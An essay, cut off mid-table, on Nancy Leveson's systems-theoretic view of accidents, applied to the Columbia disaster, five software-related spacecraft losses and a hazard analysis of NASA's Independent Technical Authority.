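# Nancy Leveson on spacecraft software accidents and NASA safety after Columbia

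## Leveson, the Columbia accident and the idea of safety as control

Nancy Leveson is an American engineer and computer scientist who studies why complex systems have accidents. She has been a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1999, and previously held a chair in computer science at the University of Washington. Her work on NASA's systems goes back at least to the early 1990s, when she chaired the committee that produced the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). In July 2001 she became a consultant to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to advise the head of NASA on hazards. She was still advising the panel when the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, and the board that investigated the accident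 consulted her as one of its outside experts.

By then Leveson had come to think that engineers misunderstood how accidents happen. She thought they should look for missing controls instead of broken parts, starting with the hardware and continuing up through the managers and agencies responsible for it.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) defines reliability as the probability that a component will behave as its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Engineers can estimate a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but its safety depends on what it connects to, so a valve that is harmless in one plant may be dangerous in another. Safety is what systems theorists call an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from the way the parts interact.

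There are two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, something breaks and may cause other things to fail. In a system accident, a term Leveson takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, the loss comes from how components interact, and it can happen even when every component works as specified.

Her example, taken from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the software should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had already gone into the reactor, but the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water,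 so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

Leveson counts no component failure in this accident. The low oil was a fault of a sort, but it did not heat the reactor. The software followed its requirements, and the relief valve worked as intended. A more reliable computer would have released the same chemicals, and so would a backup computer running the same instructions.

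Backups can even cause problems of their own. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its computer control system to protect against software errors. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the extra software that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

### What a chain of events leaves out

Most accident investigations instead treat an accident as the end of a chain of events, each leading to the next. Preventing accidents then means breaking the chain, usually by strengthening or duplicating components. Leveson agrees that this works well for physical failures in fairly simple systems. But she objects that investigators have to decide where the chain starts and what links its events, because the facts of the accident don't determine either.

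In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. He then typed R into the flight management computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes that he made the request and then typed R, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the other. Among them are that the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot, the approach chart identified Rozo as R while the computer needed the full name, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. Any of the seven could explain the link, so an investigator who blames only one leaves the other six in place for later crews.

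The starting point of a chain of events is just as open to choice. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson discusses the American helicopters that American fighters shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency. One step further back, the commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from that rule to address a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders.

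Some causes of accidents are conditions that develop over years rather than single events. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, years of cost-cutting eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce before the disaster of 1984. No single decision made the plant dangerous. Leveson concludes that if a worker had not left out one safety disk that December, something else would have set off the accident. Nobody can check this counterfactual, but a similar leak the year before, with much milder consequences, supports it.

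### STAMP

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open, and a public health system must keep contaminated water from the public. In STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce such a constraint, whether or not any component broke.

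For the reactor, Leveson gives the constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, and she translates it into a software rule to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Taken literally, the rule is slightly too weak. Some water was flowing on the day of the accident, but not enough, so the constraint has to specify an adequate flow. The slip is small, but it shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right constraint, which the reactor's programmers never had. Once it is written down, enforcing it in software may be easy.

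Constraints need someone or something to enforce them. A safety control structure runs from the legislature through regulators, company management and project managers down to operators, automatic controllers and the physical process. Each level constrains the one below through laws, standards, budgets, procedures or commands. Leveson draws two such structures side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, because the people who run a system need to know what its designers assumed. For example, doctors first used implanted pacemakers only in adults, who would lie quietly in the office while the doctor programmed the device. When children later received them too, the old hazard analysis no longer described the patients.

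Information also has to travel upwards, as feedback. Each level uses test results, audits, incident reports and sensor readings to check whether its constraints are holding. Poor feedback can be worse than none. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, an indicator showed that power had reached a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.

Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions for control, which apply whether the controller is a person, a computer program or a management team. The controller must have a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. The model may contain a single variable, as a thermostat's can, or a great many, as an air traffic controller's does. The controller uses feedback to maintain its model. A model can be wrong from the start, or it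 can become inaccurate when feedback is late, missing or misread. The controller then issues commands that would be sensible in a different situation. For example, software has raised an aircraft's landing gear while the aircraft was on the ground. Leveson holds that such mismatches between model and reality are the most common source of accidents, and of system accidents in particular.

An analyst using STAMP therefore starts from the hazard, identifies the constraints that should have prevented it, and goes through the control structure level by level looking for three sorts of flaw:

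- The controller gave a wrong command or none, because nobody had identified the hazard, because its procedure or its model was faulty, or because several controllers failed to coordinate.
- The command was right, but nobody and nothing carried it out properly.
- The feedback was missing, late or inaccurate.

Coordination is often a weak point. In one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

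The evidence for STAMP was thin in 2004, and Leveson describes the evaluation as informal. She and her colleagues had applied it to a handful of accidents, including the helicopter shootdown and the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, and found more causal factors than the official reports did. But they were testing their own method on accidents whose outcome they knew, and a longer list of factors is not necessarily more accurate. STAMP is also so broad that it is hard to imagine an accident that would refute it, since even a snapped bolt counts as inadequate control (of manufacturing, say, or of maintenance). It seems fairer to judge STAMP as a search method, by whether it leads people to hazards they would otherwise have missed.

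### Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the leading edge of the left wing, according to the executive summary of the accident report, which Spaceflight Now reproduced. The shuttle stayed in orbit for about sixteen days with a breach in its heat protection. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing, and Columbia broke up over Texas. All seven astronauts died.

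The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) published its findings in August 2003 in *Report Volume I*. The board wrote that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". It traced the organisational causes to years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and reliance on past success in place of testing.

The Rogers Commission had reported much of this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. It described a "silent safety" programme at NASA, in which budget cuts had left the safety staff short of people, resources, independence and authority. The CAIB expected to find something much better seventeen years later, and NASA's first briefings supported that expectation by describing an agency where any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. But the investigators found that the safety staff on the teams that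 dealt with the foam strike had also been largely silent.

The way NASA funded safety work explains much of the silence. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986, but its head never received that authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for funds. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. Programmes continued to buy safety services from NASA's field centres, so the managers whom the safety experts were supposed to check also funded their jobs. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters. He also ran the pre-launch safety review, so, as the CAIB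 observed, he was assessing his own activities.

The shuttle programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, about three in four. A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a technical requirement. More than 36 per cent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The main problem-reporting database included only strikes that NASA had formally declared anomalies, which hid the trend. When the engineers assessing the damage to Columbia asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, managers refused, and the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the debris was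 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

The CAIB did not use STAMP, but its findings can be restated in STAMP's terms fairly easily. The safety office could not enforce constraints on a programme that paid for it. Feedback about foam was lost on its way up the management chain, and managers kept a model of the shuttle in which foam meant repairs after landing, despite evidence that should have changed it. Leveson remarked that the Challenger and Columbia accidents had very different immediate causes but many similar systemic ones, either because NASA had not fixed the problems adequately after Challenger or because they had come back. Her agreement with the board is not independent confirmation, since she was one of its advisers.

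The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003), which was finished before the accident and lists Leveson among the panel's consultants, is more awkward evidence. The panel warned that NASA's safety offices no longer had independent lines of reporting and funding. But it also wrote that "NASA is safe" and credited excellent planning for the successful transfer of Boeing's shuttle engineering support from California. The CAIB found that the plan for that transfer was incomplete and the training of replacements uneven. It also found that Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers ran the Crater analysis without guidance from their experienced colleagues in California. So the panel correctly identified a systemic weakness months before the accident but still did not see how much danger the shuttle was in. All 11 members and consultants then on the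 panel resigned in September 2003, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003).

An organisation's faults are easy to find after an accident, but it is much harder to show which of them mattered or to recognise them beforehand. Leveson and her colleagues approached this problem with three kinds of evidence. Leveson compared the investigation reports on five spacecraft losses that involved software, to see whether the same systemic factors recurred. With Nicolas Dulac and others, she then carried out a hazard analysis of the independent technical authority that NASA set up in response to the CAIB, looking for ways the organisation could fail, much as an engineer would with a machine. Finally, they used a computer model to simulate how NASA's safety culture might strengthen or decay over the years.

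## What five spacecraft accident reports have in common

Between 1996 and 1999, software contributed to the loss of four space missions and the four-month loss of a fifth. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Leveson compared the official investigation reports on all five to look for systemic factors, meaning the reasons people had made a technical error or missed it, such as unclear responsibility or poor review. Where the investigators wrote little about how the software was developed, she drew on other sources, including a paper by the developers of one of the spacecraft. She sorted her findings into flaws in the safety culture, management problems and technical deficiencies. The method was one expert's close reading, without a scoring scheme or comparison group.

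### How the five missions went wrong

The European launcher **Ariane 5** broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives its altitude at that point as about 3,700 metres, while Leveson's paper gives 2,700. Two identical computers tracked the rocket's movement, one active and the other on standby. Both ran a function, inherited from Ariane 4, that aligned the navigation platform before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Keeping it running after lift-off let Ariane 4 engineers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes for a fresh alignment, but Ariane 5 didn't need this.

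The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The standby computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active one did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active computer also sent diagnostic data to the main flight computer, which processed it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then broke up the rocket.

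**Mars Climate Orbiter.** On its nine-month flight to Mars, the orbiter periodically fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and a program on the ground calculated the size of the push. The program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the navigators read them as newton seconds, so they underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because of the pressure of sunlight on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on 23 September 1999. Later calculations put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of about 80 that the orbiter could survive.

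**Mars Polar Lander.** The landing was due on 3 December 1999, and the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* dates the loss to that month, though Leveson's paper puts it in 2000. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The sensors typically gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface, and the software registered it as a touchdown. When the software started using the sensor data at 40 metres, it cut the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5.

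That is the most likely explanation, but nobody can confirm it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed both Mars missions for NASA, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) records that the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The review board also considered other failures plausible, including a loss of control, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

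**Titan IV/Centaur.** On 30 April 1999 the US Air Force launched a Milstar communications satellite on a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage. An engineer preparing the flight software had typed a filter constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The filter was meant to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. With the wrong constant, it reduced the measured roll rate to zero, so the flight software could not detect that the Centaur was rolling. Its commands made the vehicle roll back and forth and eventually tumble. The thrusters ran out of fuel trying to steady it, and the satellite, which had cost about $800 million, was left in an orbit too low to be useful.

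**SOHO.** NASA and the European Space Agency lost contact with this solar observatory on 25 June 1998. The operations team had rewritten its procedures to save money, reduce interruptions to the science and prolong the life of the gyroscopes. One new procedure stopped Gyro A, but its author didn't know that an automatic software function had to be switched back on afterwards, and left out the command. The spacecraft used data from the unpowered gyroscope and spun out of contact (Prokop, 2024, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*). During the emergency, the operators also blamed the wrong gyroscope and switched it off. Restoring communication took four months.

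### Behind the technical errors

Leveson regards complacency as the root of most of the other factors. The Mars Climate Orbiter investigators found a widespread belief that "orbiting Mars is routine", after JPL had successfully navigated spacecraft between planets for 30 years. The Titan programme office considered its software mature and had halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994. SOHO's operators had recovered it from its emergency mode twice about three months before the loss. Other tasks took priority over a recommended full review of the software and procedures.

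Some of this looks more like a shortage of people than complacency. NASA had reduced the job of directing SOHO's operations from a dedicated post to less than 10 per cent of one person's time, and Leveson writes that many of the staff on these projects were overworked. A warning against complacency won't help a team that knows about a risk but has nobody free to deal with it. Complacency is also easy to diagnose after an accident, because people rarely call confidence in a system complacency unless the system fails.

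The evidence for unclear responsibility is more specific, especially in the Titan case. Lockheed Martin designed and tested the filter constants, but Honeywell supplied the software that used them. A third company independently checked the flight software, using default constants instead of the ones that would fly. The Lockheed Martin group that had created the constants didn't know this. Quality assurance staff checked only that the form listing the constants had the right signatures.

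Engineers could still have caught the error on the launch pad. A rocket on the ground turns with the Earth, so the software should have shown a small roll rate, but it showed zero. An engineer at the launch site noticed this, left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin in Denver and emailed a supervisor, who was on holiday. When the engineers in Denver rang the supervisor on his return, he couldn't find the email and promised to call back. By the time he did, the engineer who had designed the filter had left the room. Nobody in Denver spoke to the person who had seen the anomaly. Craig (2010), in *Some Experience with Rockets on Software Quality & Integration*, describes the mistyped value as "in specification but out of family", meaning within the permitted range but unlike the values from other flights. He thinks a check of the prelaunch test data could have caught it.

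Warnings about Mars Climate Orbiter got lost in a similar way. Its navigators noticed discrepancies throughout the spring and summer of 1999 but reported them only informally. The project had also cancelled a daily half-turn of the spacecraft that would have offset the build-up of momentum in its flywheels. Nobody told the navigators, which may partly explain why the number of thruster firings surprised them.

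Leveson has almost no evidence about management for Ariane 5. The inquiry board wrote mainly about technical matters, and she relies on a single recommendation for closer cooperation with "clear cut authority and responsibility". She presents the management pattern as common to all five accidents, but her evidence for it comes almost entirely from the other four.

The testing problems do appear in all five:

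- The Ariane engineers left the real navigation computers out of their full flight simulations and used software models of them instead.
- The Titan engineers tested with default constants even when they were investigating the strange readings just before launch.
- SOHO's simulator did not include all the changes that engineers had made to the software on the spacecraft.
- Testers found wiring errors in Mars Polar Lander but did not rerun the tests that could have exposed the software flaw.
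- For Mars Climate Orbiter, the developers had calculated the expected answer for the acceptance test by hand, and had made the same units error in it.

Leveson warns against reading too much into such lists, because after an accident it is always easy to think of a test that would have caught the fault. There were also reasons for some of the omissions. Lions and his colleagues accepted the technical arguments for leaving out the navigation computers, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals, but they thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better.

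### Did the software do what it was designed to do?

Leveson's central claim is that software seldom breaks and usually does what its designers intended, even when that is dangerous. If she is right, these losses were system accidents, and more reliable software would not have prevented them.

Ariane 5 is the clearest case of software that met its specification and still caused a loss. The supplier of the navigation computer had followed a specification that said the processor should stop after any error. Mars Polar Lander is another case, if the likeliest explanation of its loss is correct. The system requirements called for protection against premature touchdown signals, but the software requirements did not describe the false signals that the legs would produce. Even after the loss, JPL's hazard analysis listed hardware hazards in detail but gave only one for software, that it "fails to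 execute properly". Engineers looking for that hazard would miss software that executes properly but shuts down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson makes an exception for Titan because the cause was a typing error. She should probably have made one for Mars Climate Orbiter too. NASA's investigators found that the existing interface documents required metric units, so the program that calculated the thruster effects broke its specification. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) also attributes the loss to a verification process that never confirmed that the software met its requirements. The developers themselves said that the specification required metric units, although Leveson discusses conflicting accounts, including a journalist's report that JPL had never specified the units. SOHO's onboard computer carried out the commands it received, but the person who wrote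 them had made a mistake. Leveson's claim therefore fits two of the five losses well, and the others only if "designed" covers any instructions the computer received.

The best support comes from Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She compared errors that could have endangered the spacecraft with those that could not, and found that the two kinds tended to have different causes. The dangerous ones came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Unlike Leveson, Lutz had a comparison group and did not choose her cases because a mission had failed. But her sample includes only errors caught in testing, and errors that testing misses may be different.

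Gérard Le Lann, a French computer scientist, goes further in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, arguing that software errors did not cause the Ariane 5 failure at all. He blames system engineering, because nobody told the software engineers that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. The next two flights succeeded with the alignment function switched off after lift-off, so in his view correcting its code was irrelevant. By contrast, *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) uses the accident to promote a method in which programmers write into each piece of software the conditions it depends on.

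Le Lann is right that switching off the function would have saved the rocket, and this was also the inquiry board's first recommendation. But protecting the conversion would have saved it too, and so might a computer that kept sending its best estimate instead of shutting down. He singles out the system engineering mistake because nothing comes before it in his causal graph, but that depends on where he starts the graph. His reading is still close to Leveson's, since both trace the failure to what engineers asked the software to do.

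### Backups, reuse and unneeded functions

Ariane 5's backup navigation computer didn't help because it ran the same software on the same input as the primary. A second computer at the English chemical reactor would have been no help for the same reason.

When separate teams write different programs for the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. An experiment that Leveson published with John Knight in 1986 contradicted the assumption that such programs fail independently. This kind of backup is therefore less valuable than engineers had assumed, but it isn't worthless, and Leveson goes too far when she writes that redundancy "only makes the problem worse". Prokop recommends backups that are much simpler than the main software and have different requirements, which should at least avoid copying a wrong requirement into both systems.

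Leveson also writes that safe use of software in one setting "provides no information" about its safety in another. On Ariane 4, the horizontal velocity could never get high enough to cause the overflow, so years of successful flights had never tested the weak point. The engineers had analysed seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the horizontal one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation computer's specification, which made it much harder to notice that this belief no longer held.

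Mars Climate Orbiter's developers reused thruster software from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. The earlier team had put the conversion factor of 4.45 inside an equation, without an obvious comment. The new spacecraft had a different thruster, so the developers replaced the equation with one from the manufacturer and lost the conversion. Managers had accepted that the software was "just like" its predecessor. In an older case that Craig describes, a commercial Titan rocket failed to release its satellite in 1990. The previous flight had carried two satellites, and engineers got the software and wiring configuration wrong when they changed to one.

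Even so, "no information" is an overstatement. Past flights are good evidence about conditions that the old and new missions share, but the differences need analysis. Leveson partly accepts this when she calls the Ariane team's reluctance to change working software well founded, because changes often introduce errors, as they did on SOHO. Her practical advice to analyse reused software in its new setting before relying on it does not depend on the stronger claim.

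Two of the losses clearly involved software functions that nobody needed. Ariane 5's engineers kept the alignment function for "commonality" with Ariane 4, and the Titan filter stayed in for "consistency" after the satellite's manufacturer had decided it was unnecessary. Leveson adds SOHO, where an existing function could have done the job of the new one. She also includes Mars Polar Lander, a weaker example because the lander needed its touchdown software. The engineers had started that software early to avoid sudden changes in the computer's workload. She leaves out Mars Climate Orbiter because its investigators did not discuss the software's features.

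Every extra function gives engineers more to test and more ways to make a mistake. But many spacecraft presumably carry unused code without trouble, and removing it is also risky. We can't tell from the five accidents which risk is greater. Under the Ariane board's rule, no function should run in flight unless the mission needs it. This avoids some of the difficulty, because engineers can switch a function off without rewriting the code around it.

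### What the successful missions looked like

Leveson looked only at losses, which is the main weakness of her study. If successful missions had equally vague responsibilities and equally poor tests, those factors would not explain much. The five cases are also less independent than they appear. The two Mars missions belonged to one project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both spacecraft as well as the Centaur, so a problem at that company could explain part of the pattern.

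The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team made a partial comparison between three lost missions (Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2, a pair of probes that travelled with the lander) and three successful ones (Mars Global Surveyor, Pathfinder and Deep Space 1). The Mars missions followed NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy of the 1990s, which aimed to get more out of smaller budgets. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the team found that Global Surveyor and Pathfinder had experienced managers and adequate margins, while the orbiter and the lander had inexperienced managers and inadequate margins, and together were underfunded by about 30 per cent from the start.

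Deep Space 1 is the most informative of the six missions because, like the failed ones, it began with an inexperienced manager and inadequate margins. JPL sent in senior managers to help, and the project reduced its goals and postponed the launch. So these weaknesses did not make failure inevitable, at least when someone noticed them and had the authority to delay. This supports Leveson's emphasis on management, although six missions are a small sample and the reviewers already knew which ones had failed.

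The comparison supports her technical findings less. Pathfinder, one of the successes, also had a serious software fault. A mistake in how it prioritised tasks delayed its images and, by Prokop's account, almost caused NASA to lose the mission. Good management had not prevented the fault. Because Pathfinder survived, a study limited to losses would have missed the case.

### Software failures since 2004

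Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, surveyed 55 significant software incidents from 1962 to 2023. The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of them and stopped producing output in the other 15 per cent. Restarting the computer seldom helped with wrong output. Prokop judged, with hindsight, that additional code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents. Most of that code would have handled situations that the designers had not foreseen or fully understood. No incident came from a fault in an operating system or a programming language.

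Her list includes Leveson's five accidents, so the overall figures are not an independent test. But 25 of the incidents happened after 2004, and in 20 of those the software gave a wrong output. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after their software responded to a faulty sensor in a way nobody had anticipated. In 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander when the software rejected altitude data during the descent to the Moon. One exception is the Israeli lander Beresheet, whose computer restarted during its descent in 2019 and shut down the engine.

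Prokop also counted only failures and close calls, and she included medical devices and internet services as well as spacecraft. Her figures support Leveson's view that engineers should worry more about software doing the wrong thing than about software stopping. They can't be used to test the claims about complacency and unclear responsibility, because Prokop classified failures by how they appeared in operation and chose not to examine why people had written the software that way.

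## A hazard analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA hired Jerome Lederer, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, to build a safety programme. In 2004 Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argued in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that this programme had kept its name but lost most of its functions. Some had disappeared and contractors had taken over others.

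The best example in the analysis is a panel that NASA set up in 1981 to review hazards on the shuttle. At first its chair and members came from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme then asked to send advisers, who became members after a few years and later began to take the lead. By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired it, against NASA's own rules. The panel could also review only "out-of-family" problems, meaning ones that NASA had not met and analysed before. Foam strikes were familiar, so the panel could not review them.

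Hazard analysis declined too. In 1995 a review led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, called the shuttle mature, recommended less safety work and dismissed people who objected as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". NASA made a contractor, United Space Alliance, responsible for shuttle safety, and it delegated hazard analysis to Boeing. By 2001 Boeing had to analyse only the failure of individual components, so nobody had to look for dangerous interactions across the whole vehicle. NASA's procedures also let engineers close a hazard once they had planned a fix, even before making it.

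Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld leave open whether NASA's engineers never really accepted the safety programme or whether it decayed later. The answer affects the remedy, because independence can protect a programme from budget pressure but can't make engineers want it. They also go further than their evidence when they write that NASA's safety problems had made an accident "almost inevitable". They show that the safeguards had weakened, but not how many more flights the shuttle could have made without an accident.

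### Normal accidents, reliable organisations and accepted faults

Sociologists already had several explanations for accidents like this. Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision, described a "normalisation of deviance". Each time a shuttle comes back safely despite an unexpected fault, people have a little more reason to accept the fault, until it seems routine. Her account fits the history of the foam very well, and the CAIB drew on it. It explains less about how the review panel lost its independence through a series of appointments, although Vaughan also wrote about the effect of budgets and schedules on NASA.

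Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex (the parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee) and tightly coupled (trouble spreads before anyone can stop it). He thought backups only add to the complexity. If he is right about the shuttle, reorganising the safety staff could make only a limited difference.

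Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow about complexity and the limits of backups, but object to his classifying whole industries. He puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He rates manufacturing much lower, but many refineries and chemical plants have poor safety records. Engineers also choose how tightly to couple a design, and spacecraft designers usually keep the coupling loose. Engineers can make a system safer without adding to it, for example by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one.

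The nuclear weapons example is weaker than it looks. The same paper mentions Scott Sagan's history of near misses with these weapons, and says it could be read as a story of luck. But the objection to classifying by industry seems right, and Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred complexity partly from accident rates.

In research on high reliability organisations, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied groups that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. They found that these groups paid close attention to small problems and were willing to let the people who knew most make decisions, whatever their rank. Leveson and colleagues reply that a good record doesn't show which practices produced it. That is a fair criticism, though her study of five spacecraft losses has a similar flaw, because losses alone don't show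 which practices caused them.

They also think these organisations were unusual because their technology was stable and well understood, and safety was almost their whole job. In peacetime, a carrier can cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. The shuttle programme had a deadline for finishing the space station, and before the accident NASA had given its staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to it.

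Letting junior people make decisions is safe in some situations but not in others. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing but can't order one, and aborting is usually safe because the sky around the ship is clear. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot and the controller may both lack the information to prevent this, so the procedures or the runways have to change.

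Still, high reliability theory has a good point about Columbia. Taking the pictures of the wing that engineers wanted would have been about as harmless as aborting a landing, so managers would have risked little by deferring to the engineers. The argument has continued for two decades, and a paper on healthcare that Leveson's group at MIT lists for January 2026 again contrasts the group's approach with high reliability practices.

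### How NASA designed the new authority

The CAIB recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. The model was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which a technical authority makes safety-related decisions instead of the programme manager. NASA recruited people with SUBSAFE experience to help design its own version.

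In May 2004, nine months after the CAIB reported, Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) found that NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details. By then NASA had opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a separate body that investigates technical problems on request. The center had taken on 49 requests in six months.

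The plan of March 2005 gave the authority to NASA's Chief Engineer, who reported to the head of the agency. One person couldn't review every technical decision, so the Chief Engineer delegated, or "warranted", parts of the job to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. A system warrant holder set the technical requirements for a particular system, approved any waivers and judged day to day whether the system was safe. A discipline warrant holder was responsible for one technical specialism across NASA, including its standards.

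The warrant holders relied on trusted agents, who represented them at meetings, sent them information about projects and screened proposed changes. Warrant holders had a management chain and budget separate from those of the programmes, but trusted agents did not, and worked for a project and a warrant holder at the same time.

### From one hazard to 250 risks

NASA asked Leveson's group to study the plan, and the group sent its report, *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*, to the Office of the Chief Engineer in June 2005. The ITA programme paid for part of the research, so the group was assessing one of its own sponsors. A later report by the group for NASA's exploration directorate, the *ESMD Final Report*, describes the method in seven steps:

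1. Name the hazard and work out what the organisation must do to prevent it.
2. Draw the safety control structure, with everyone's duties and the feedback they need.
3. Trace each requirement to the people responsible for it.
4. Look for ways in which each duty could go wrong.
5. Sort the resulting risks by urgency.
6. Simulate how the organisation might change over time.
7. Recommend improvements and measures to watch.

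The hazard was "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". This is much broader than a hazard in a machine, such as a train moving with its doors open. It is also harder to identify, because people may disagree about whether a decision was poor until they see its results.

The group derived four main requirements from the hazard:

- Safety considerations come first in technical decisions.
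- Highly qualified experts make the safety-related technical decisions, with wide participation by the workforce.
- Safety analyses are available from the earliest stages of a project and stay in use throughout the system's life.
- Employees have ways to express technical concerns, and NASA has a process for resolving them.

Eighteen more specific requirements came under these. One was that safety-related technical decisions must be independent of cost and schedule. Another was that engineers must evaluate every in-flight anomaly for its contribution to hazards, which would have applied to foam.

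The first requirement is in tension with the group's later criticism of high reliability theory, where Leveson and colleagues write that simply putting safety first would mean never launching a spacecraft. The group partly avoids the problem by limiting the requirement to technical decisions. Whoever makes the final decision must weigh safety openly against the programme's other goals.

Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the requirements came from her general principles of safety management, the Challenger and Columbia reports, and other critiques of NASA. The analysis could therefore find departures from those principles but not test whether the principles were right.

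Next the group traced each requirement to particular jobs. The Chief Engineer, for example, was responsible for keeping safety standards up to date. But discipline warrant holders also approved standards in their own fields, their trusted agents sat on the standards committees, and the safety office at headquarters wrote standards for hazard analysis. The plan had a gap if no job matched a requirement, and if several did, people might give conflicting instructions or each assume someone else was doing the work.

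To find out how a single duty could go wrong, the group used STPA, a hazard analysis technique Leveson based on STAMP. STPA covers four ways a control action can be dangerous. The table shows these four ways for a door that should cut off high-voltage power, and then for the Chief Engineer's duty to develop and maintain standards.

| How control can fail | The door and the power | The Chief Engineer's standards |
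|---|---|---|
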